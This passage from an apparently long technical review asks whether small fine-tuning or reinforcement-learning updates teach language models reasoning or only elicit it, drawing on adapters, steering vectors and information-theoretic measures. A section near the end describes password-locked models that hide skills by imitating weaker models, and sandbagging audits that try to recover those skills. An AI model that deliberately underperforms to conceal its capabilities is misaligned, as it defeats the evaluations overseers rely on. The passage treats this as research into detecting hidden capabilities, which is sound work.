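| Finished pretraining | 67.2 | 85.3 | 19.2 | 29.7 | 23.0 | 75.6 |

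The second and third checkpoints ended up almost equally good at following instructions, but the second got fewer than half as many GSM8K problems right. The final stage of pretraining, which included extra material on science and mathematics, gave the model something the update could not replace. The similar instruction-following scores suggest that the update still worked properly on the older weights, although mathematics may be easier to disrupt.

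The earliest checkpoint is harder to interpret. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 25.0%, the level of guessing, to 1.4%. The update must have stopped it from giving valid answers, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failure.

An earlier checkpoint is usually both weaker and further from the finished model in its weights, and either could make a transfer fail. Another of Lin and colleagues' experiments shows how much distance matters. They fine-tuned five OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each checkpoint's update to the others. These are GSM8K scores for three of them:

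| Recipient | Before | Best update from another checkpoint | Update from the far end of pretraining | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 (300,000 steps) | 13.2 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| Checkpoint 3 (929,000 steps) | 24.4 | 39.8 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Checkpoint 5 (end of the final stage) | 65.5 | 77.1 | 19.6 | 75.5 |

The update from checkpoint 5 didn't improve checkpoint 3's score, but training checkpoint 3 directly on the same examples raised it by 36 points. The failed transfer alone therefore doesn't show that checkpoint 3 had no ability to bring out or couldn't learn. The update from checkpoint 1 cut the strongest model's score from 65.5% to 19.6%, but further training on the mathematics examples then raised it to 78.6%.

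Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between nearby checkpoints and that stronger models benefit more from it. The evidence that distance matters is good, but the evidence that strength matters is weaker because the strong checkpoints were also much closer together. Checkpoints 4 and 5 are 6,000 training steps apart, while checkpoints 1 and 2 are 300,000 apart.

The size of the update doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. *PRISM* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the weights of two models by almost the same amount whether or not they had first gone through an extra stage of training. The proportion of weights that changed was also nearly the same, but the resulting models performed differently.

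In a cleaner experiment, researchers could make two copies of one checkpoint and continue pretraining one on mathematics and the other on unrelated text until both were equally far from the model that supplied the update. They would then add the same reasoning update to both copies. They would also test a second update, such as one for following instructions, to check that the copies' weights were still compatible with the source model's. If the second update worked on both copies but the reasoning update helped only the one trained on mathematics, much of the ability must have come from the recipient. If the reasoning update helped both equally, the ability probably came from the update.

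## What a small update changes inside the model

If fine-tuning only brings out an existing ability, the update should switch on mechanisms that the base model already has. Researchers can look for these mechanisms in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes each token. They can also change the base model's activations directly and see whether it reasons better.

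### Reading a rank-1 adapter

The rank-1 adapter from the introduction, trained on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1, is unusually easy to examine. Besides the AIME, Ward and colleagues tried it on two larger tests:

| Test | Untrained | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

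On the AIME, solving one problem more or less with the adapter would move the recovery share by 9 points.

For any input x, a rank-1 adapter adds some multiple of its column vector b, and its row vector a determines the multiple:

ΔWx = (a · x) b

The multiple, a · x, is a single number. This adapter covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so it produces 448 such numbers per token and affects the model only through them.

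For each part of the adapter, Ward and colleagues collected the text that produced the strongest responses and had a language model describe what the examples had in common. One part responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and another to the numbers that mark positions in a molecule. About 22% of the parts had one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for the base model's neurons. The adapter responded more often than those neurons to answers, instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases typical of reasoning.

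The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the 448 numbers as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Sixty-two percent of its roughly 2,000 working features had one clear meaning.

These descriptions cover only what each part of the adapter detects, not how it responds, which depends on b. Any competent language model can recognise an exponent or the word "Wait", so the base model could probably already recognise much of what the adapter detects. But a rule linking an input to a response can be new even if the model could already recognise the input and produce the response.

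Ward and colleagues switched off parts of the adapter to find out which ones matter. The model scored lower without the attention parts but still beat the base model. Without the feed-forward parts, it did badly on all three tests and fell below the base model on one. But the parts were trained together, so removing some of them may have disrupted the rest. The feed-forward parts also hold about three quarters of the adapter's parameters, because their matrices are larger.

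A fully fine-tuned model gives a similar result. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from R1's solutions, and replaced its feed-forward weights with those of its base model. The resulting model showed little sign of long reasoning.

Ward and colleagues couldn't confirm that individual parts of the adapter cause the behaviour their descriptions suggest. Pushing the model along the directions associated with these parts had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack whichever direction they used. They also studied only one model, mostly on mathematical tests, and they suspect that larger training sets would teach mechanisms this adapter lacks.

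### An old direction with a new effect

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting a direction taken from a reasoning model makes that same model backtrack more or less often. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) then asked, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, whether the direction was there before the fine-tuning.

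They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write 300 solutions and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through this model and through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the overall average from the average at those points gave one direction for each model. Finally, they added each direction to each model's activations as it wrote:

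| Source of the direction | Effect on the base model | Effect on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
| Fine-tuned model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would score near 0. So the base model already represented something that comes before a backtrack, and fine-tuning added the response to it.

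It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", and it is active throughout the text, often where no backtracking follows. The researchers think it is one of several signals that work together. The base model produced it while reading the fine-tuned model's solutions, but this doesn't show that it would do so while writing its own. The researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed backtracking that the base model expressed in other words.

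Other comparisons find more that is new in the fine-tuned model. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports that a base model and its fine-tuned version share many of the features that make "wait" more or less likely, but that a substantial number exist only in the fine-tuned model.

Backtracking may also be a small part of what fine-tuning changes. Hu and colleagues trained a set of sparse features to reproduce the difference between the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version. They estimated that about 9% of the features concerned reasoning behaviour, 37% technical content and 48% general language. Removing the 2.4% of features responsible for words like "wait" shortened responses by more than half, without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from better knowledge of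 the subject. They also warn that we can't tell from the text that activates a feature whether the base model already represented the same thing.

### The same vector at every token

A more direct test is to leave every weight as it is and add a fixed vector to the activations. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector after each layer:

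h' = h + s

Here h is the layer's output for a token, and s is the same for every token of every problem. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's size. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on the base model's own attempts, so no fine-tuned model helped at any point. These are GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K, and the recovery shares follow from them:

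| Base model | Untrained | Vectors only | Full fine-tuning | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |

When they trained and tested on MATH instead, the shares ran from 80% to 116%.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. This conclusion depends on their stated working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones. The assumption is partly right. A fixed vector contains nothing about the particular problem, so the original weights must do all the calculation specific to it. But the vector also changes what later layers compute. For example, if a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and its input is always −1,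 adding 2 to that input makes it active. Many such shifts together could produce a calculation that the base model never performed.

The untrained scores have the same problem as those in the TinyLoRA experiments, because an answer counted only if it was correct and in a special box. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the grader and measured the same untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B at 51.9% on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B at 45.6%. From those starting points, the vectors would recover about 80% of the gain in both models. On MATH, they measured the untrained Llama at 32.3%, higher than the 27.4% that Sinii and colleagues report for it after full fine-tuning. The two groups prompted and graded the models differently, but much of the apparent gain must come from formatting.

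A follow-up shows how simple some of the rest can be. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, random sampling | 14.3 |
| Untrained, always choosing the likeliest token | 24.8 |
| One vector, last layer only | 29.4 |
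| One vector, a middle layer only | 40.0 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 |

The last-layer vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. The added word supplies no mathematical knowledge, so this part of the gain came from eliciting ability the model already had. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best opening word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. About two thirds of that model's gain over random sampling came from always choosing the most likely token, which requires no training.

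The vectors in the middle layers did more, and nobody has yet explained them as simply. The researchers found that the second-to-last layer worked mainly through the feed-forward part and favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early.

### Vectors that depend on a fine-tuned model

Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model much more help. They sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and trained a vector for each kind. The base model then wrote solutions with the reasoning model running beside it:

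1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the base model writes it.
2. If they disagree, a program reads the reasoning model's activations to decide which kind of step is due.
3. The program adds the vector for that step to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

With four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this recovered about 76% of the gain on average, while steering 5% to 12% of the tokens. With models trained on R1's solutions by SFT, it recovered 11%. (That figure matches the published scores only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four SFT models alone averaged about 8%.)

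The cleanest comparison uses one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two reasoning models with similar final scores. On MATH-500, steering recovered 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 15% of the gain from SFT. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while SFT teaches it new ones. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, made the first claim about reasoning models in general, and the 2026 version limits it to reinforcement learning.

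The vectors matter, because random vectors of the same size lowered the scores. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. But the reasoning model determines when to steer and which vector to use, and its own tokens were the training targets for the vectors. The researchers argue that so little steering can't supply the answers, but a rough count makes this less certain. In a 500-token solution with 40 steered tokens, the choice of positions and of 15 kinds of step could carry about 360 bits, while a three-digit answer takes 10. Such general vectors probably don't pass on answers, but they could pass on good decisions about what to try. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports that about 8% of tokens account for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model, mostly early tokens that set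 the approach.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one fixed vector per layer to imitate a model that had gone through reinforcement learning, which removed the need for a second model when generating text. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks in mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. However, some of the starting models had already learned long reasoning from R1, so the vectors didn't have to supply it.

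When the model to imitate had not gone through reinforcement learning, the fixed vectors did much worse and sometimes failed completely. Cai and colleagues attribute this to how differently the two models write. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and fixed vectors worked about equally well when the difference was small, but when it was large, full fine-tuning did best and fixed vectors did worst, because the necessary correction changed from token to token. This could also explain why Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter recovered most of the gain from R1's solutions while Venhoff and colleagues' vectors did not, since a rank-1 adapter adjusts its strength at every token.

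Reasoning also doesn't depend on any single set of vectors. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets one after another, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth.

### Old parts and new routines

Fixed vectors can also recover a high share of the gains from reinforcement learning outside reasoning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that they recover 90% to 96% of what it adds to image generators, and that they did equally well on prompts the base model got right only 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning may make simple changes like this whatever the task.

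Finding old features inside a new behaviour doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited the behaviour or taught it, because any fine-tuned model will build on the features it has. The models that learned to combine text functions, for example, used functions they had already practised. In the backtracking experiment, the base model already had the direction, which can be cited as evidence of elicitation. But the base model made no use of it, and only the fine-tuned weights link that signal to a fresh attempt, which can be cited as evidence of teaching.

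A more informative test is whether the original weights can produce the same behaviour with help that contains nothing about the problem. They can often produce the behaviour that results from reinforcement learning on mathematics, sometimes with one added word. This is good evidence that much of the gain was within the base model's reach. Researchers have mostly failed to use fixed vectors to reproduce the behaviour that results from training on a stronger model's solutions. This suggests that the model had to learn something from that training, although a better search might still find vectors that work.

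## Whether the size of an update limits the capability it adds

The size of an update puts an exact limit on how many different models it can produce. At most 2ᵏ different updates fit in k bits, so they can turn the base model into at most 2ᵏ different models if we fix the base model, the number format, the prompts and the method of sampling answers.

The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained hold 208 bits, which allows up to 2²⁰⁸ models (about 4 × 10⁶²), far too many to test one by one. But the base weights and TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices determine all of these models before training starts, and training only selects one.

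The size of an update limits how much arbitrary information it can add. The 1,000 random extensions in the office directory from earlier contain about 13,000 bits, so a 208-bit update can reliably supply only about 15 of them.

A few bits can select a very difficult skill. If a computer has a calculator and a strong chess program, one bit is enough to select either one.

Stated precisely, the argument from size is that if nobody could describe a skill from scratch in 208 bits, the base model must have supplied most of the information behind it. This doesn't show that the base model already had the skill. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model knew every text function before the second stage of training but still mostly failed to combine them.

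### Large updates that do nothing and small ones that do a lot

Swapping the neurons in the two-neuron network from earlier changed every weight but none of the answers. Randomly reordering the 4,096 hidden units in a feed-forward layer moves nearly all of them, so it changes most of the layer's weights, but it also leaves the answers the same and adds no ability. Writing down the new order takes about 43,000 bits, roughly 200 times as many as TinyLoRA's 208.

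A very small update can also unlock a large capability that the model already has. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals, to test methods for finding such capabilities. In the simplest imaginable version, one number inside the model is 1 when the password is present and 0 otherwise, and the hidden skill works only when the number is 1. Fixing that number at 1 would unlock the skill for every prompt. A real model may spread this mechanism over many weights, but in principle, changing a single weight could raise a test score from 0% to 100%.

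In this example the model had the skill before the update. But a one-bit switch could also connect two skills that the model had never used together, which would produce a new combination.

### How many bits an adapter can hold

An adapter's file size overstates what it can store, because training doesn't make use of every digit of every parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measures the usable capacity. The researchers trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Picking one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions let a compression program write the sequence in 200 bits, the adapter has stored the other 504. The researchers tried several numbers of sequences, took the largest total and divided it by the number of trainable parameters:

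| Frozen model | What they trained | Training steps | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 2.2 million weights | All weights | 256,000 | 3.95 |
| | LoRA, rank 16 | 256,000 | 3.40 |
| | LoRA, rank 1 | 256,000 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoRA, rank 1 | 64,000 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LoRA, rank 1 | 16,000 | 2.00 |

The 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines assumed is therefore about right, and perhaps a little low. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters has room for 6 million bits:

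6,000,000 ÷ 704 ≈ 8,500 random sequences

That is about 750 kilobytes of data in a 6-megabyte file. At the same rate, 13 parameters would hold 26 bits of data in 208 bits of storage, although the researchers didn't test TinyLoRA.

These figures are lower limits, because the stored amount was still rising slowly when training stopped. They also depend on which matrices the adapter modifies. On the small model, adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of similar size on the attention matrices. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion weights, so the figures for larger models may differ.

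The researchers also attached a rank-16 adapter to a model with random weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random model couldn't make confident predictions. When they added one trainable number to scale the model's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on a pretrained model with the same addition. So an adapter's capacity for arbitrary data hardly depends on what the base model knows. Reasoning scores do depend on that knowledge, so we can't use the adapter's capacity to work out what the base model contributed.

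Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. The researchers trained rank-4 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to add three-digit numbers, using the same 2,000 problems for SFT and for GRPO. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. The SFT adapters stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples and the GRPO adapters about 57, out of a capacity of more than 4 million bits. These counts exclude whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, which also uses capacity.

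In a second task, the training answers contained hidden random codes. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code and so had nothing to reinforce. The GRPO runs also used a tenth of the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. Both adapters had enough room for the codes, so what they learned depended on the training signal, not their size.

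### The shortest program for a task

The superficial alignment hypothesis says that models learn nearly everything in pretraining, but it doesn't say how much "nearly everything" is. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the phrase with a number of bits. The complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

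A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems without any model would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English. If it can use a good language model, it might need only a short prompt. On this definition, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, short programs can do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

No method can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers looked for short ones in three ways:

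- **Prompts:** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples and perhaps some instructions.
- **Data:** The program contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- **Parameters:** The program contains the weights of a LoRA adapter.

A program's length is the length of its Python script plus the data or weights that came with it. Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest lengths, data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

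The three models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, and the tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and following instructions. With no help, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, as the shortest ones mostly were, the script took up 3,704 bits and the prompt fewer than 700. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that.

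In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In instruction following, the models reached their best scores with larger programs, slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, high scores were possible, but the best ones needed long programs:

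| Pretrained model | Test | Best score | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | Following instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

After the developers' own post-training, the scores were higher, and lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. According to the paper's conclusion, less than a kilobyte is enough for high performance.

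The 6.2-gigabyte figure, about the size of the whole model, is probably much too high. The GSM8K training set used for fine-tuning compresses to about 4 megabytes, and a program with that data and the right settings could in principle repeat the fine-tuning and produce the same weights.

Post-training cuts the program from megabytes to about a kilobyte by putting the missing information into the weights, where the program no longer has to supply it. The post-training of both models included the training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, so the program would have shrunk whether post-training brought out an old ability or taught a new one. The long programs for the pretrained models are more relevant to the dispute, because they suggest that a few hundred bytes can bring out much of the ability but not all of it, unless shorter programs exist that the researchers didn't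 find.

### Excess description length

Task complexity measures the finished update. Donoway and colleagues measure what a model absorbs from its training data, and hope to tell elicitation from teaching by how this changes as the data grow. Their excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on the i-th training example, just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

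In a thought experiment, two people have identical copies of the base model and the same list of questions. The first also has the answers and sends them to the second one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The sum in brackets is the message's total length, and n × L is the length needed to send n new answers using the finished model. The difference is the information the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

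If the answers are random, the EDL is zero on average, even if the model memorises every one. For example, a model trained on half of an office directory and tested on the other half would have an EDL near zero, although it had learned hundreds of telephone numbers. EDL measures how much a model learns about rules that carry over to new cases, and it leaves out unrelated facts the model learns.

One of Donoway and colleagues' simplified models describes a task with several separate parts, where the learner can't do the task reliably until it has seen an example of each part. If there are 10 parts and examples arrive at random, this takes about 29 examples on average, because many of them repeat a part the learner has already seen. A simpler version shows why the EDL behaves differently in the two cases. Suppose the loss starts at 5 bits and ends at 1. With elicitation, a single example is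 enough to bring it down. With teaching, nothing changes until the fourth example:

| Number of training examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL per example, elicitation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| EDL per example, teaching | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With eight examples, both models improve by the same amount, but the total EDL is 4 bits for elicitation and 16 for teaching. Donoway and colleagues predict the same pattern for real models. When training elicits an ability, the EDL per example should fall from the start, and the total should be small for the size of the improvement. When training teaches an ability, the EDL per example may rise before it falls, and the total should be larger. Learning the answer format can cause a misleading early fall, so they recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

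They report that experiments with Llama, Qwen and other models confirm the pattern. In one experiment, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation made a later multiplication task look like elicitation and cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. They also report that, in teaching, adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning once they must absorb more than about 1 bit per trainable parameter, while in elicitation this happens at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. The teaching threshold is fairly close to the measured capacity of adapters, so those adapters may be running out of capacity, but the elicitation threshold is so far below it that something else must be limiting them.

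Their claim that a yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule governs the data is wrong as stated, because such a label provides at most 1 bit on average. A single surprising label can provide more. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits, but this happens only once in 1,024 times. The limit of one bit per reward in reinforcement learning is also an average, so a rare success can be much more informative than a typical attempt.

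EDL has two limitations that matter for reasoning. Donoway and colleagues define it for supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work. Also, if a model can learn a short rule for combining familiar skills from one or two examples, the EDL will be small and the learning will look like elicitation, even if the model had never combined those skills before.

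### Counting the parameters needed for elicitation

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the size of an update by the number of trained parameters instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across tasks and model families and extended to reasoning models.

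The curve shows how many trained parameters are enough when the choice is random, so a better way of choosing them might need fewer. Random choice also keeps the description of the update short, because a program can recreate the positions from a single seed. If someone instead searched an 8-billion-weight model for the best 100 weights to change, listing their positions would take about 28 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits needed to store each new value.

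The researchers think such curves might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. To do that, they would need curves for tasks where the model is known to lack the ability, because a steep curve may also reflect an easy task or a simple change of format.

### Guarantees from small updates

Counting possible models has a practical use. If someone tests millions of models on the same problems, one of them may do well by luck. If there are only a few candidates, luck is a much less likely explanation for a high score. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* turns this idea into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

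accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − penalty

penalty = (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2m)

C is the size of the compressed update in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of attempts at each when measuring accuracy. The mathematics dataset had about 456,000 problems. With 64 attempts at each and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Size of update | Penalty |
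|---|---|
| 208 bits | 1.5 points |
| 6,000 bits | 7.6 points |
| 100,000 bits | 31 points |
| 6,000,000 bits | More than 100 points, so no guarantee |

*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2026), a summary of the same work, says the update has to fit in a few kilobytes, less than 1/500 the size of a rank-1 adapter for the 4-billion-parameter model in the experiments.

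The researchers first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate it. The model with the TinyLoRA update wrote its own attempts, and the predictions of the model with the larger update provided feedback on every token. The researchers then rounded each TinyLoRA parameter to one of five values, which takes 2.3 bits per parameter. The rounded update kept 84% to 97% of the larger update's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Its guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's measured accuracy.

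The researchers say this indicates that training gave the base model new capabilities. The guarantee doesn't establish that, because it covers only how well the fine-tuned model will do on new problems of the same kind, not what the base model could have done with a better prompt or more attempts. For general knowledge and database queries, answers also had to follow a required format to count, so some of the improvement may again come from better formatting.

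The guarantee also requires that the base model was built without using the training problems. Many of them come from public datasets, and if Qwen3.5's pretraining data included them, the true accuracy on new problems could be below the guaranteed level.

### The cost of finding a small update

Training the same kind of TinyLoRA update directly by reinforcement learning, without the larger adapter as a teacher, gave a guaranteed accuracy that was 15% lower on average. Better settings existed at that size, but direct training didn't find them. The guarantee counts only the final update, not the larger adapter or any of the attempts used to train it.

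The other measures have the same gap. Task complexity counts the finished program but not the search for it or the Python libraries it uses. EDL counts the bits in the training answers but leaves out repeated passes through the data and the work of writing the answers. Adapter capacity leaves out the training, which ran for as many as 256,000 steps, and the elicitation curves count parameters but not the training that set them.

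A short description can be impossible to find. Someone who has a file encrypted with a 128-bit key in some sense has the whole text and needs only 128 more bits to read it, but trying every key would take far longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, a base model could be 208 bits away from an ability that no practical amount of training would bring out.

With four parameters or fewer, even the simple search described earlier quickly found good settings for TinyLoRA, which it could not do for an encryption key. The ease of this search is better evidence for elicitation than the small size of the 26-byte update.

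These counts also leave out the computation the model does when it answers. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet they determine perfect play, given unlimited time to calculate. Similarly, a tiny update that makes a model write 5,000 tokens instead of 500 makes it do about ten times as much computation on each problem. Some of the ability may come from those extra tokens, which a user could perhaps have obtained from the base model by asking it to keep working.

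## Whether the same small update works on models that lack the ability

The size of an update doesn't show where an ability came from. A more direct test keeps the training recipe and update size fixed and varies only what the base model knows. If small updates elicit existing abilities, an update that works on a model with the ability should fail on a model without it. If the updates are small only because training is efficient, an update of the same size should also be able to teach a new ability, provided the update has enough capacity to store it.

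A small update can be enough to teach a network a simple skill. In 2018, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained networks that started with random weights and learned Pong by adjusting 6,000 numbers. Reasoning in language models is harder to test, partly because a failure may have nothing to do with the size of the update. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes, so it may fail on a model without the ability whether it trains 13 parameters or all of them. The failure of a small update is evidence about size only if full fine-tuning succeeds on the same model.

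### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

The test needs models whose abilities researchers already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning a model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained this locked model further, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden skill came back. The score with the password shows how much skill there was to recover.

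In programming and mathematics, training on a single correct solution from GPT-4 often recovered most of the hidden skill. At about 1 bit per token, a 500-token solution contains about 500 bits, far too few to teach a model competition mathematics. Recovering the skill on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information.

Training could also fail to bring out a skill the model certainly had. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely wrote a correct solution.

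Hiding a skill by fine-tuning may leave it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that applied made-up functions to lists of numbers. Unlocking the skill took two to four times as many examples when the models had learned the locked behaviour from the start as when they had been locked by later fine-tuning, though the number was still small. The researchers counted examples, not trained parameters, so the results don't show how small the weight update could have been.

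*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, found that one correct demonstration restored the hidden skill in every locked model. But it sometimes also improved models that had never been locked, so a quick gain doesn't prove that a skill was hidden. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also describes password-locked models as easy to unlock by prompting or further training.

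### Choosing what goes into pretraining

Researchers can study models that lack a skill by pretraining small models on data they control, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with their symbol-replacement rules. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used arithmetic word problems, choosing how many operations each required and what it was about, such as zoo animals or teachers in a school. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens, then trained them with GRPO. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

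One set of models saw only problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining. The researchers gave them up to 128 attempts at each test problem:

| Operations in the problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solved nearly all within 128 attempts | More reliable on the first attempt, but solved no more within 128 |
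| 11 to 14 | Solved some | Solved more |
| 15 to 20 | Solved almost none | Solved more |

The share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond what the model could do. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why other researchers who test reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of mathematics find that it makes models more reliable, while those who test it on unfamiliar tasks find new abilities.

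Another experiment pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second, and varied the second setting's share of the data. Reinforcement learning then used problems from both settings, with up to 20 operations. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models didn't learn to solve its longer problems. If it made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, they learned to solve even the longest, and success within 128 attempts rose by up to 60%. Many of their correct solutions to longer problems had a different structure from those in the first setting, so the models weren't just reusing those solutions with different nouns.

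These results fit the view that training can add new combinations of familiar parts. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do, but only if pretraining had supplied the parts.

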